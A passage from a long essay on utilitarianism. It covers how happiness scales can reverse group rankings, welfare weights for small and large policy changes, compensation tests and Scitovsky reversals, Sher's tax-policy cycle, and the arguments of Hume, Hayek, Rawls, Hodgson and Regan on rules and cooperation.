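| South | 35 | 25 | 40 | 2.05 | 2.18 |

South is happier on average with the first set of numbers and North with the second, though both sets keep the steps in the right order. The averages can reverse because South has more people at both the top and the bottom. If one town had a larger share of people above each step, no relabelling that kept the steps in order would reverse the averages.

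Even that would not satisfy Bond and Lang, because two people who both answer "pretty happy" may not be equally happy. Economists often deal with this by assuming that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. But if *h* is a measure of happiness, e^*h* puts everyone in the same order, and its average is

e^(μ + σ²/2)

So the average now depends on the spread. If one group has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the first is happier on the original measure, but on the new one it averages 4.5 and the second averages 7.6. If the happier group has the wider spread, a curve that bends the other way will reverse the ranking. Bond and Lang conclude that the bell-curve method settles which group is happier only if the two spreads are exactly equal. They tested nine well-known areas of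 happiness research, including the effects of marriage, children and disability and the claim that happiness dips in middle age, and none of the findings held without extra assumptions.

Researchers could compare medians instead, since the middle person stays the same however we relabel the steps of the scale. But a utilitarian needs totals, which depend on the average.

### How far the scale would have to bend

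Some relabellings are much stranger than others. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, a paper they updated in June 2026, measure how uneven the gaps between steps are:

C = (standard deviation of the gaps) ÷ (largest possible standard deviation)

C is 0 if all the gaps between steps are equal, and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. On a three-step scale, C is the distance between the middle step's number and 2. South's lead over North disappears when that number reaches 2.09, so C is only 0.09. If five of South's unhappiest people had been very happy instead, South's average would have been 2.15, and the middle step's number would have had to reach 2.27 for the lead to disappear.

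To find out which bends are realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur ran an online survey in April 2026 with 578 people in the United States and 549 in the United Kingdom. After answering the life-satisfaction question, people placed eleven markers on a line to show how far apart the numbers from 0 to 10 had seemed to them. The nine markers between the endpoints started at random positions so that people would not simply accept an even spacing. Among the 883 who passed the checks on attention and understanding, the average C was 0.17. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few had a C above 0.5.

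People may not know how they use a scale, so it helps that other methods gave similar results. In one, people rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then gave their actual height. The average height at each rating shows how the steps are spaced, and these averages implied a C of about 0.14. For weight, the figure was 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another. This method assumes that people use a height scale the same way they use a satisfaction scale.

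Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 papers on well-being in leading economics journals. If any relabelling is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change sign, which supports Bond and Lang. With C between 0.15 and 0.20, the share falls to 25%, and almost none of the main results that were statistically significant at the 5% level can change sign. Sign changes were also less likely in studies that used natural experiments, such as a policy reform that affected some people and not others. These figures support conclusions about the direction of effects, for example that unemployment makes people less satisfied. The support is weaker for populations unlike the American and British volunteers, whose scale use supplied the benchmark.

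The sizes of effects are much less secure than their signs, and a WELLBY calculation depends on the sizes. For nine of the studies, Kaiser and Lepinteur compared the effect of unemployment with that of income, measured on a logarithmic scale. With realistic bends, the average ratio between them could be anywhere from 2 to 5. An unemployed person would need about seven times the income to be as satisfied as before at a ratio of 2, and nearly 150 times at a ratio of 5.

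A larger dataset narrows the range but does not remove the problem. In a survey of 1.2 million Americans, if the steps on the scale are evenly spaced, someone on the median income of $54,000 would need another $226,000 a year to make up for unemployment. With C up to 0.2, the figure runs from $186,000 to $312,000. The estimated loss from unemployment in the survey is 0.66 points, which would come to about £8,600 at the Treasury's £13,000 a point. The income-based figures are so much larger because income has only a small measured effect on satisfaction, so it takes a lot of income to offset a loss. The Treasury avoids such large sums by fixing a price for each point, but its answer then depends heavily on that price.

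### Whether people use the scale alike

Two people with equally good lives may give different answers, because one avoids the extremes of the scale or tends to rate everything highly. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, test for this with calibration questions, which have the same correct answer for everyone. A made-up case shows how these can work. Ann and Ben rate the darkness of two grey squares on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct answers are 40 and 80. Ben gives 40 and 80, and Ann gives 50 and 70, so her ratings fit the formula

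rating = 30 + 0.5 × true value

The 30 is how far Ann shifts her answers, and the 0.5 is how much she squeezes them together. Suppose Ann rates her satisfaction with life at 65 and Ben rates his at 68. If they rate their lives as they rate the squares, Ann's true figure is (65 − 30) ÷ 0.5 = 70, and she is more satisfied than Ben.

Benjamin and colleagues put their calibration questions to about 3,350 people on Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They found that people used the scales in substantially different ways, which were related to demographic characteristics. So if older people rate everything higher than younger people do, surveying more of both will not correct a comparison between them. Caspar Kaiser, who reviewed the paper for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, called it a major innovation in method but thought it needed more diverse and reliable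 samples.

Kaiser's own slider experiment had a more favourable result, but it measured something different, namely how unevenly people space the steps of the rating scale. Age, sex, income and similar characteristics together explained less than 6% of the variation between people. The two results are compatible because a group can space its steps evenly and still rate everything two points too high.

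Some people also answer life-satisfaction questions using only a few round numbers, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that education predicts this habit, as does income to a lesser extent. Correcting for it helps explain why education seemed to add little or nothing to life satisfaction once researchers controlled for income. The correction also raises the estimated effect of income, which would lower the very large estimates of the income needed to compensate for unemployment.

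### Groups, individuals and the size of the change

Larger groups make a comparison more precise. Suppose that individual answers on the 0–10 scale have a standard deviation of 2. With 50 people in each group, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.4 points, twice the effect of the training programme. With 5,000 in each group, the standard error is 0.04, and the programme's effect is easy to detect. The Treasury's guidance therefore assigns almost no confidence to very small trials of fairly trivial measures.

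Random assignment balances many of the differences in how people use rating scales, because each group will contain about as many people who rate everything highly. It fails if the programme changes how people answer, for example by teaching them to speak more cheerfully about their lives. Comparisons between countries or generations are not randomised, so differences in scale use can bias them.

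The evidence supports very little when comparing the well-being of two individuals. If Ann answers 7 and Ben answers 6, the gap may come entirely from how they use the scale. A QALY score doesn't help, because it shows how the public on average values a patient's state, not how much that patient minds it. According to the Green Book, its values for health and for reduced risks of death are also population averages and are not intended for emergencies or rescues, so the medic at the rockfall could not use them. A critic who trusts the weighing of consequences only in local choices might expect comparisons between individuals to be better supported, though people in small groups can still bargain.

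The guidance advises against using life satisfaction to value small changes, such as an extra trip to the cinema or a slightly safer road, because they are unlikely to alter anyone's answer to a question about life as a whole. It also warns against using the method for changes that have not already happened somewhere in some form, because there are no survey answers to learn from. Researchers can estimate how losing a job affects satisfaction because millions of people have lost one, but they have no comparable evidence about life under institutions that nobody has tried.

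## Why might adding up gains and losses work for small changes and fail for large ones?

Small, familiar changes are easier to study than new institutions. We can also estimate a small change's effect on total well-being by multiplying each person's gain or loss in money by a weight and adding up the results. The same calculation can be badly wrong for a large change, even with perfect measurements of everyone's well-being.

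### Welfare weights

Suppose that total well-being, W, depends on each person's income, y:

W = u(y₁) + u(y₂) + … + u(yₙ)

If a person's income rises a little, her well-being rises by about the extra income multiplied by the slope of u at her present income. This slope is her welfare weight, g, the social value of one more pound for her. Adding up everyone's changes gives the local rule:

change in W ≈ g₁ × Δy₁ + g₂ × Δy₂ + … + gₙ × Δyₙ

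Here Δy is the change in a person's income. Economists often take u to be the natural logarithm of income, so a 1% rise adds the same well-being at any income, and the welfare weight is 1/y. A pound is therefore worth a hundred times as much to a person with an income of £1,000, whose weight is 0.001, as to a person with an income of £100,000, whose weight is 0.00001.

Now suppose a government takes £99,900 from the rich person and gives £50,000 to the poor one, with the rest lost. Using the starting weights, the poor person gains 50,000 × 0.001 = 50 and the rich person loses 99,900 × 0.00001 = 1, so total well-being should rise by about 49. But the poor person now has £51,000, so her true gain is ln 51,000 − ln 1,000 = 3.9. The rich person has only £100 left, so his true loss is ln 100,000 − ln 100 = 6.9, and total well-being falls by about 3.

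The table shows smaller versions of the same transfer.

| Taken from the rich person | Given to the poor person | Change by the starting weights | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| £99.90 | £50 | +0.049 | +0.048 |
| £999 | £500 | +0.49 | +0.40 |
| £9,990 | £5,000 | +4.9 | +1.7 |
| £49,950 | £25,000 | +24.5 | +2.6 |
| £99,900 | £50,000 | +49.0 | −3.0 |

The starting weights work well for the smallest transfer because they hardly change during it. In the largest transfer, the last pound the poor person receives is worth about a fiftieth of the first, and the last pound taken from the rich person is worth a thousand times the first. Half the money is wasted, so the transfer does good only while the rich person has more than twice the poor person's income. A government that moved the money a little at a time and recalculated the weights after each step would therefore stop after taking about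 £49,000.

We can calculate the total even for the largest transfer by applying the logarithm to the incomes before and after. But this requires the whole curve of u from £100 to £100,000, whereas the local rule requires only its slope at two points. People who roughly agree on how much more a pound is worth to the poor than to the rich today may disagree about the rest of the curve. This gives some support to the view that weighing consequences is more reliable for small changes.

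A change is "small" here if it is small relative to each affected person's income, however many people it affects. Adding up gains and losses works well if 60 million people each lose £5, even though the total is £300 million. But if a new road puts one shopkeeper out of business, the same method may badly misjudge the shopkeeper's loss.

### What we can ignore when changes are small

The local rule also lets analysts ignore most changes in behaviour. Imagine a worker for whom the effort of earning £y is as bad as losing £y²/80,000. With no income tax, she does best to earn £40,000, which takes effort as bad as losing £20,000 and leaves her £20,000 better off than if she did not work. A 1% tax on £40,000 is £400, and she works slightly less in response and ends up £398 worse off. A 50% tax on £40,000 is £20,000, but she ends up only £15,000 worse off, because she halves her earnings and saves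 a lot of effort. According to the envelope theorem, someone who has already chosen what is best for her gains almost nothing by adjusting to a small change. An analyst who knows her present earnings can therefore estimate the harm of a small tax without predicting how she will react.

Small policies also have little effect on one another. Suppose a training programme and a wage subsidy would each be worth £10 million at full size, but their combined value would be £8 million less than the sum because they help many of the same people. At one-hundredth of full size, each is worth £100,000 and the overlap reduces their combined value by only £800. *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty* (2025) relies on this to compare spending on different American policies, using estimates for more than 149 of them. It calculates the benefit of spending slightly more on a policy as what the recipients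 would pay for it, multiplied by their average welfare weight, and leaves out interactions between policies.

Researchers who use such methods often warn against applying them to large changes. *Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (2025) estimates only the effects of marginal reforms and notes that methods for larger reforms often rely on strong assumptions. *When Does Social Discounting Favor the Young* (2026) compares the welfare weights of younger and older people. It treats these weights as local to the policy being studied and says that ranking policies globally requires further assumptions.

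The weights can still determine which of two policies is better. *What is the public's social welfare function* (2026) estimates weights from a British survey. In its example, two policies cost the same, but one moves 1,000 people from level 2 of a scale to level 3, and the other moves 1,500 people from level 8 to level 9. The second policy helps more people, but the median weights are 100 for an improvement at level 2 and 50 for one at level 8, so the first has the higher weighted total, 100,000 to 75,000.

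### Cost-benefit analysis and compensation

Cost-benefit analysis usually leaves the weights out. Analysts add up what the winners would pay for a project, subtract what the losers would need to be as well off as before, and recommend the project if the result is positive. This counts a pound as equally valuable to everyone. The usual defence is the compensation test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 and 1940. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do so. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* points out that the hypothetical transfers are of goods or money, not utility. The test therefore seemed to offer a way round Robbins's objection to comparing utility between people.

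The test gives much the same verdict for small changes wherever we start, but the starting point matters for large ones. Suppose Ann and Ben have £1,000 each, and Ben has the use of a field. Each person's well-being is the logarithm of their money, plus 2 for Ann or 1.1 for Ben if they have the field. Giving Ann the field would raise total well-being by 0.9. The table shows what each would pay or accept for the whole field and for a strip worth a hundredth as much to both.

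| | Whole field | Strip |
|---|---|---|
| Most Ann would pay to get it from Ben | £865 | £19.80 |
| Least Ben would accept to give it up | £2,004 | £11.06 |
| Most Ben would pay to get it back | £667 | £10.94 |
| Least Ann would accept to give it back | £6,389 | £20.20 |

Moving the strip to Ann passes the test, and moving it back fails. Moving the whole field fails in either direction, so the test favours whoever already has it. Ann can't pay more than the £1,000 she has to get the field, but that doesn't limit what she would demand to give it up.

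In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky described the opposite problem, in which a change and its reversal both pass. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) discusses a later example from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, in which a man and a woman would each rather have one unit of wheat and one of cotton than two units of either.

| | Man | Woman |
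|---|---|---|
| Before the project | 2 wheat | 1 cotton |
| After the project | 1 wheat | 2 cotton |

The project passes the test because the woman could give the man one of her two units of cotton. He would then have one unit of each good, which he prefers to two of wheat, and she would have one unit of cotton, as she did before the project. But undoing the project also passes. In the original position, the man could give the woman one of his two units of wheat. She would then have one unit of each good, which she prefers to two of cotton, and he would have one unit of wheat, as he does under the project. An official who applied the test afresh each time could therefore approve the project, then approve undoing it, and repeat this indefinitely.

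Scitovsky's remedy was a double test, which rejects a change if its reversal would also pass. *The Use of the Measures of Economic Surplus in Cost‐Benefit Analysis* reports that analysts consider the paradox in theory but seldom in practice. This may be reasonable, since Schmitz and Zerbe (2008) argue in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis* that reversals can occur only in very limited circumstances. Just and colleagues at first claimed that, when an economy's productive capacity is fixed, a reversal requires an inferior good, meaning one that people buy less of as they get richer. They withdrew this claim in an erratum, *Scitovsky reversals in benefit-cost analysis with normal goods* (2013), which shows that reversals are possible with ordinary goods. But the two people's tastes must then change in opposite ways as they get richer, so that one person's luxury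 is the other's necessity, and Just and colleagues think this highly unlikely.

They also point out that Coleman's man and woman are not making the best of either situation. If an acre can produce either a unit of wheat or a unit of cotton, the man could grow one unit of each before the project, and the woman could do the same after it. Neither the project nor its reversal then passes the test. This removes the contradiction but leaves the two situations unranked. The man does better in one and the woman in the other, so choosing between the situations requires comparing the two people's gains, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

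In a review article on cost-benefit analysis, Blackorby and Donaldson (1990) object to the sum of money gains as well as to the test. They argue that the sum can be positive even when the winners could not compensate the losers. Reversals and cycles can be ruled out only if all households have almost identical preferences of a special kind, which real households do not have. Caradonna and Raines's tax example has a similar problem, since losses measured in pounds had no common unit.

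### Projects that change prices

A small country that can't affect world prices can value a project's exports at those prices. When a project is large enough to change prices, economists advise analysts to account for the change. Suppose a dam adds 100 million units of electricity to the 500 million already on sale and cuts the price from 10p to 6p a unit. The extra electricity is worth £10 million at the old price and £6 million at the new one. The standard estimate is halfway between, £8 million, because the first extra units go to buyers who would have paid nearly 10p and the last to buyers who would pay only 6p.

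The lower price also saves buyers 4p on each of the 500 million units they were already buying, or £20 million in all, and costs existing producers the same amount. This transfer cancels out in an unweighted sum, so analysts may leave it out, but it is two and a half times as large as the direct benefit. If a pound is worth 1.5 times as much to buyers as to the producers' owners, the transfer adds £10 million, more than the direct benefit. So the usual advice for a large project is to predict the new prices and incomes, compare each person's situation with and without the project, and report who gains and who loses. If any incomes change a lot, analysts should calculate well-being before and after, as we did with the logarithm, instead of applying today's weights to the whole change.

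Just and colleagues reply that most projects can be made larger or smaller, so officials can usually choose among many similar versions. This is often true of dams and roads, but it is less clear what a slightly smaller version of a new court system would be.

### Weights without a total

The calculations so far have started with total well-being and used its slope as the weights. Two economists have proposed leaving out the total and choosing the weights directly. Saez and Stantcheva (2016), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, propose that a society give each person's gains and losses whatever weight its sense of fairness requires. Take a small tax reform that leaves the government's revenue unchanged. If ΔT is the change in a person's tax bill, the reform is an improvement when

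g₁ × ΔT₁ + g₂ × ΔT₂ + … + gₙ × ΔTₙ < 0

The weighted tax cuts must add up to more than the weighted tax rises. A tax system is optimal if no small reform of this kind can improve it.

A utilitarian would base the weights on how much well-being an extra pound produces. A society with libertarian sympathies could give more weight to people who already pay more tax, and one concerned with poverty could count only the gains and losses of people below the poverty line. The weights could also depend on whether people earned their income or were lucky, or on how hard they would have worked without taxes. In slides from 2014, Saez and Stantcheva argue that policymakers consider reforms to the existing system rather than stating an objective and maximising it.

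Judging small changes by a weighted sum of gains and losses is close to what someone who accepts consequentialism only as a heuristic might want. It leaves room for values that utilitarians reject, and the sum need not come from any overall measure of how good a society is.

### Sher's cycle

Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, proves that the approach leads to contradictions unless the weights have a nearly utilitarian form. He first shows how judgements about small reforms lead to judgements about large ones. If a continuous series of small changes leads from one tax system to another, and each change is an improvement, then the last system is better than the first. If each change makes things neither better nor worse, the two systems are equally good. In the same way, someone who knows the slope of a hillside at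 every point can work out how much higher the top is than the bottom.

He then shows how this leads to trouble with libertarian weights. Suppose half the population was born in odd years and half in even years, and that everyone is like the worker described earlier, who earns £40,000 when there is no tax on extra earnings. The government can combine a tax on earnings with a fixed charge, and can tax the two groups differently. Consider four policies:

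| Policy | Tax per odd-year person | Tax per even-year person | Net gain from working, odd-year | Net gain from working, even-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd pays | £20,000 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Even pays | £0 | £20,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Odd pays, plus transfer | £20,100 | −£100 | −£100 | £100 |
| Even pays, plus transfer | £100 | £19,900 | −£100 | £100 |

Under "Odd pays", odd-year people face only a fixed charge of £20,000. They earn £40,000, but the charge and the effort together use up the whole benefit of working. Even-year people face a 100% tax on earnings, so they don't work and pay no tax. "Even pays" swaps the two groups. The transfer takes £100 from each odd-year person and gives it to an even-year person. All four policies raise the same revenue.

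The weights then rank the policies in a circle:

1. "Odd pays" is as good as "Even pays". The government can move gradually from one to the other, adjusting the tax rates and fixed charges so that revenue stays the same and nobody gains or loses at any point. Partway along, for example, odd-year people might pay £12,800 and even-year people £7,200.
2. "Even pays, plus transfer" is better than "Even pays". Even-year people pay more tax, so they have the higher weight, and the transfer benefits them.
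3. "Odd pays, plus transfer" is as good as "Even pays, plus transfer", because nobody gains or loses on the way between them.
4. "Odd pays" is better than "Odd pays, plus transfer", because the transfer now takes money from the people with the higher weight.

Together, the steps imply that "Odd pays" is better than itself. This contradiction arises because odd-year people are equally well off under "Odd pays" and "Even pays", but their weight is high under one and low under the other.

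In Sher's model, weights avoid such cycles only if a person's weight never changes while her well-being stays the same. He proves that weights of this kind always come from a generalised utilitarian function:

W = F₁(u₁) + F₂(u₂) + … + Fₙ(uₙ)

Each person's F can be any smooth function that rises with their well-being, so the total may give extra weight to badly off people or to people with particular characteristics. If the weights don't come from such a function, there are always four policies that raise equal revenue and form a cycle, even when everyone faces the same tax schedule. Poverty weights that depend only on consumption also fail, because a person who works and spends more may rise above the poverty line, which lowers her weight, without being any better off.

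### What a consistent local rule implies

If the weights are consistent, adding up the small changes gives a ranking of large ones. Someone who applies such weights to every possible small reform, and accepts Sher's principles for combining them, must accept that tax systems far from the present one can be ranked too. In the logarithm example, if we move the money a pound at a time and update the weights as we go, the small changes add up to the true total of −3.

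Sher's result falls short of proving utilitarianism, because a generalised utilitarian function can favour some people over others, which utilitarians do not allow. The function is a sum partly because Sher's model bases each person's weight only on her own consumption, income and characteristics. A weight that depended on everyone else's position could fit a different ranking, such as one that combines average well-being with the well-being of the worst off. The model also assumes that the cost of effort in pounds doesn't depend on how rich a person is, and the condition for consistency changes without this assumption.

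The theorem also doesn't help anyone find out what a large reform would do. A critic can accept that a ranking of large changes exists and still say that nobody knows enough to use it. The theorem counts against the stronger claim that weighing gains and losses makes sense for small changes but that there is nothing to weigh in large ones.

### Do the small steps have to be joined together?

A defender of Saez and Stantcheva can reply that a government needs weights only for its present tax system, because it looks for a small improvement, makes it, and has no reason to compare very different systems. Sher gives two answers in the 2021 version of his paper. First, if the government makes an improvement, it will have a new tax system and will need weights for that one too. Second, if we understand why some people's gains deserve more weight than others', we already know what the weights would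 be in other circumstances, so we can check whether the resulting comparisons are consistent.

He also shows that cycles can occur among policies as close to the present one as we like, so a government that considers only small reforms can still contradict itself. This could leave everyone poorer. In the odd and even example, suppose someone who pays about £20,000 in tax has a weight of 2, someone who pays about £0 has a weight of 1, and adding or removing the transfer costs everyone £10. Adding the transfer under "Even pays" gives even-year people a net £90 and costs odd-year people £110. The weighted total is 2 × 90 − 110 = +70, so this still counts as an improvement. Removing the transfer under "Odd pays" has the same score. A government that went round the whole circle would end up with its original policy and everyone £20 poorer, though no step would have looked like a mistake.

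Like the woman with the job offer, a government could avoid this by remembering its past decisions, but it would then be relying on something other than the weights. It could also give up the idea that the weighted sum shows which policy is *better*. Sher accepts that what we ought to do may not be a matter of bringing about the best outcome, and that economic advice could rest on principles instead. His argument rules out only methods that have people maximise something locally without a consistent ranking behind it. He suggests that a libertarian could treat taxation itself as bad because it violates people's entitlements, and balance this against well-being. The resulting ranking would have no cycles, though it might rank one policy above another that is better for everyone.

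Judging changes one small step at a time can also mean missing large improvements. Suppose a country would be better off if everyone drove on the other side of the road. Moving one driver in a hundred would cause crashes, so anyone who judged the change by its first small step would reject it. Alice and Barbara had the same problem when each was singing the wrong part. Seeing that the switch is worthwhile requires comparing the two complete arrangements, which a person who weighs consequences only for small changes cannot do.

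## Do institutions depend on rules that are followed whatever the consequences?

A rule about which side of the road to drive on helps only if other people follow it too. The philosopher David Hume thought that justice, by which he mainly meant respect for property and promises, works the same way. He wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that "a single act of justice is frequently contrary to public interest". For example, a good man who returns a fortune to a miser acts justly, though the money could do more good elsewhere. Yet Hume thought that society, and every individual in it, needed the whole scheme of such acts.

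Both claims can be true, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 1,000 poor borrowers owe money to rich lenders, and that each borrower would gain 3 more units of well-being from keeping the money than a lender would lose. The lenders tolerate 100 defaults a year but stop lending after one more, which lowers the well-being of the poor by 10,000 units. Each of the first 100 defaults raises total well-being by 3 units, but if all 1,000 borrowers default, the total falls by 7,000, because the 10,000 units lost when lending stops outweigh the 3,000 gained from the defaults.

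A borrower who has no idea how many others will default has about one chance in 1,000 of being the one whose default ends the lending. Defaulting therefore has an expected cost of 10 units and a gain of 3, so she should repay. But if she is confident that fewer than 100 people will default, the consequences favour keeping the money. If all the borrowers reason this way from the same evidence, the lending stops.

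In a later book, Hume compared benevolence to a wall, which rises with every stone that anyone adds, and justice to a vault, whose stones would fall if they did not hold one another up. People who weigh the effects of acts one at a time treat the good each act does as independent of other acts, as in the wall. But Hume defended justice by its good effects, so a consequentialist can accept his point and judge the whole system of justice instead of each act.

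### Hayek's argument from ignorance

The economist Friedrich Hayek quotes Hume's remark in the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976), where he argues against utilitarianism in general. He is concerned with what he calls a Great Society, in which most members never meet one another. Even in a modern welfare state, people satisfy most of their daily needs through processes whose details no government knows. A legislator therefore can't choose between two sets of rules by adding up their effects on each person, because most of those effects are unpredictable.

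This ignorance about whom a rule will favour allows strangers to agree on it even when they disagree about whose needs matter most. Mothers of desperately ill children will never agree whose child the doctor should see first, but before anyone falls ill they will readily agree that he should visit in some regular order that makes him more efficient. Suppose that six children fall ill, and that the doctor would reach five in time on a fixed route but only three if he stopped to hear each mother's case. Beforehand, the route raises every child's chance of being treated in time from a half to five-sixths. Hayek says that this is all we mean when we call a rule better for everyone, since some people will end up worse off under it.

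The rule works only if the doctor sticks to it. Once he leaves his route for a mother who persuades him that her child is a special case, other mothers have reason to plead too, and soon he is reaching three children again. Hayek concludes that judges and citizens must apply such rules even when they can see that the result in a particular case is bad. He compares a rule to the pocket knife that a walker carries without knowing what she will need it for. Groups learned by trial and error which rules to follow, and those with more effective rules prevailed, even if their members never understood why.

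Hayek uses this against both main kinds of utilitarian. An act utilitarian would have to know all the effects of each act, and people who knew that much would not need rules. "Rules are a device for coping with our constitutional ignorance," he writes. A rule utilitarian, who judges acts by rules and rules by their effects, can't assess any rule by itself. A rule that cattle owners must pay for trampled crops may be valuable where farmers leave their fields open, but nearly pointless where the law makes farmers fence them. We can judge one rule only by taking others for granted, so we can never justify the whole system at once. Hayek thinks we can improve it only from within, by asking whether a rule fits the rest. For example, custom may allow a landowner to let his waste water drain onto a neighbour's field. If he stops it anyway, his neighbours' plans go wrong less often, and they may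 copy him.

### How much of this can a utilitarian accept?

The charge that act utilitarians assume omniscience is unfair. Hayek himself quotes Sidgwick's instruction to compare the pleasures and pains we can foresee as *probable* results. A utilitarian can also use Bales's distinction to defend following rules while keeping total well-being as the standard. The case for the doctor's route also rests on a comparison of chances. Hayek allows us to aim at the greatest happiness if we don't imagine that we can calculate it, and suggests that we improve the opportunities of "any unknown person picked at random". This is close to Harsanyi's observer, who has an equal chance of becoming anyone, except that Harsanyi puts a number on how good each person's position is.

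The point about interlocking rules is stronger, but a rule utilitarian can answer it by comparing whole codes. Two rules about cattle and fences, each of which a society can have or not have, give only four possible codes, but twenty such rules give more than a million. Nobody could forecast the effects of every code, but one of them could still be best. Hayek has therefore shown that rule utilitarianism is what Lyons calls opaque, but he hasn't shown that it is ambiguous.

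Hayek's own alternative depends on how much we can trust inherited rules. A group may prevail because it is good at war, or because it makes half its members serve the other half, and neither would show that its rules are good for the people who live under them. Hayek also concedes that evolved rules may prevent frequent small disturbances but fail against rare causes of total social disruption. A farming people may have good customs for sharing water in ordinary summers but none for a drought that comes every 300 years. To prepare for that drought, somebody has to think about consequences that no tradition has recorded.

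Scholars disagree about whether Hayek was a consequentialist. He says his account of rules might be called utilitarian in a wide sense that also covers Aristotle and Hume. *Was Friedrich August Hayek a Utilitarian?* (Šimo 2025) argues that he valued individual liberty for its own sake and described its benefits to persuade people who might undervalue it. If so, he has a standard other than good outcomes, which a critic who calls consequentialism a heuristic needs. If not, he objects to a method of choosing rules, and good outcomes remain the reason for having them.

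### Legislators and judges

A utilitarian could want judges to ignore the effects of a particular verdict, as John Rawls explained in *Two concepts of rules* (1955), before he became a critic of utilitarianism. He imagines a boy who asks why a certain man went to jail. His father answers that the man robbed a bank and that a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put one another in jail at all, the father will talk about protecting the public. Rawls thinks both answers are right, because the first justifies an act within a practice and the second justifies the practice. A judge should therefore look back to the crime, while a legislator should look ahead to the effects.

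Utilitarians can answer the objection that they would punish an innocent person to prevent a riot by judging the institution that would allow it. Rawls imagines one called "telishment", which lets senior officials convict an innocent person whenever they think this will deter a wave of crime. A legislator has to consider what such an institution would do over many years. Officials could abuse it, nobody could be sure that a convicted person was guilty, and everyone would wonder whether they would be next. The utilitarian case for ordinary courts is therefore strong, but it depends on these forecasts. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare raise the question of whether utilitarian reasons would lead to a system that punishes only the guilty. A legislator who expected better results from locking up dangerous people before they had done anything would have no utilitarian reason to refuse.

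Rawls also distinguishes two views of rules. On the summary view, a rule records what has usually worked best, as Smart's rules of thumb do, so a person may set it aside in a case that is clearly different. On the practice view, the rules come first and make certain acts possible. There are no strikes without the rules of baseball, and a batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole has misunderstood the game. Rawls thinks someone who makes a promise similarly gives up the general excuse that breaking it would do more good, though the practice may allow particular excuses.

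The comparison with baseball explains what a promise is better than it explains why anyone should keep one. The umpire will not give the batter a fourth strike, but the poor borrower can keep the money even though she may fully understand what she promised. If total well-being justifies the practice, she can still ask why it doesn't also justify her default when the lending would continue anyway.

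### Would promises survive among utilitarians?

The legal philosopher D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that if everyone reasoned like this borrower, there would be no practice of promising to take advantage of. He imagined a society of perfectly rational act utilitarians who all know that this is what they are. The argument about telling the truth, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* summarises, runs roughly as follows:

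1. Telling the truth is useful because hearers expect it and act on what they hear.
2. A perfect act utilitarian tells the truth only when this has better results than lying.
3. It has better results only if the hearer is likely to believe it.
4. A rational hearer will believe it only if she expects the speaker to tell the truth, which depends on whether the speaker expects her to believe it.

Each expectation depends on the other, so neither can form first. Promises have the same problem, because keeping one does special good only if the other person is relying on it.

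Suppose Ann knows which of two wells is clean, and Ben has to choose one to drink from. Clean water is worth 10 and dirty water nothing.

| What Ann does | What Ben does | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Names the clean well | Goes to the well she names | 10 |
| Names the dirty well | Goes to the other one | 10 |
| Names a well at random | Ignores her and guesses | 5 |

In the last row, Ann gains nothing by starting to tell the truth, because Ben isn't listening, and Ben gains nothing by starting to listen, because Ann's words are random. Each does as much good as possible given what the other does, yet Ben drinks dirty water half the time.

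The philosopher David Lewis replied in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972) that Hodgson had tacitly assumed that these people know only what his example states. If Ann and Ben also know that people in their town normally tell the truth, Ben has reason to believe Ann, so Ann has reason to be truthful, and both are still rational utilitarians. Lewis made this argument even though he rejected consequentialism as an everyday ethics, as Nolan explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* (2021).

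In *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, Adrian Piper argues that Lewis's reply begs the question, because the town's habits come from people who were not perfect act utilitarians and so don't show what perfect ones would do. She thinks an answer to Hodgson would have to show that utilitarian reasoning could create the practice by itself. Piper is right that it could not, since the third row of the table is as stable as the first. But Hodgson claimed that the benefits of truth-telling would disappear, and to refute him Lewis needs to describe only one consistent case in which they don't. People who converted to act utilitarianism would remember how they used to talk, and if each expected the others to go on talking that way, each would have reason to do so.

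Other utilitarians tried to explain how people could communicate without inherited habits. Peter Singer argued that a hearer is at least as likely to believe a remark as to disbelieve it, and that even a slight tendency towards belief will grow because each person's expectation strengthens the other's. J. L. Mackie imagined two people about to collide on a pavement, one of whom calls out, "Go to your left!" He thought the other would see that the caller only wanted to avoid a collision, and would obey. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, answers that the hearer may simply ignore the sound. If nobody had ever communicated by speech, she would have better reason to think that the caller was enjoying the sensation in his throat.

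### Two buttons

Donald Regan, an American legal scholar and philosopher, makes a weaker claim than Hodgson's, and it is much harder to answer. Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. Neither can influence the other's choice, and the value of the result depends on what both of them do:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

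If neither pushes, they are stuck as Alice and Barbara were when each was singing the wrong part. Each has done what act utilitarianism requires, because pushing alone would have made things worse, but they get 6 when they could have had 10. Unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, they want the same thing, and neither has been selfish or made a mistake.

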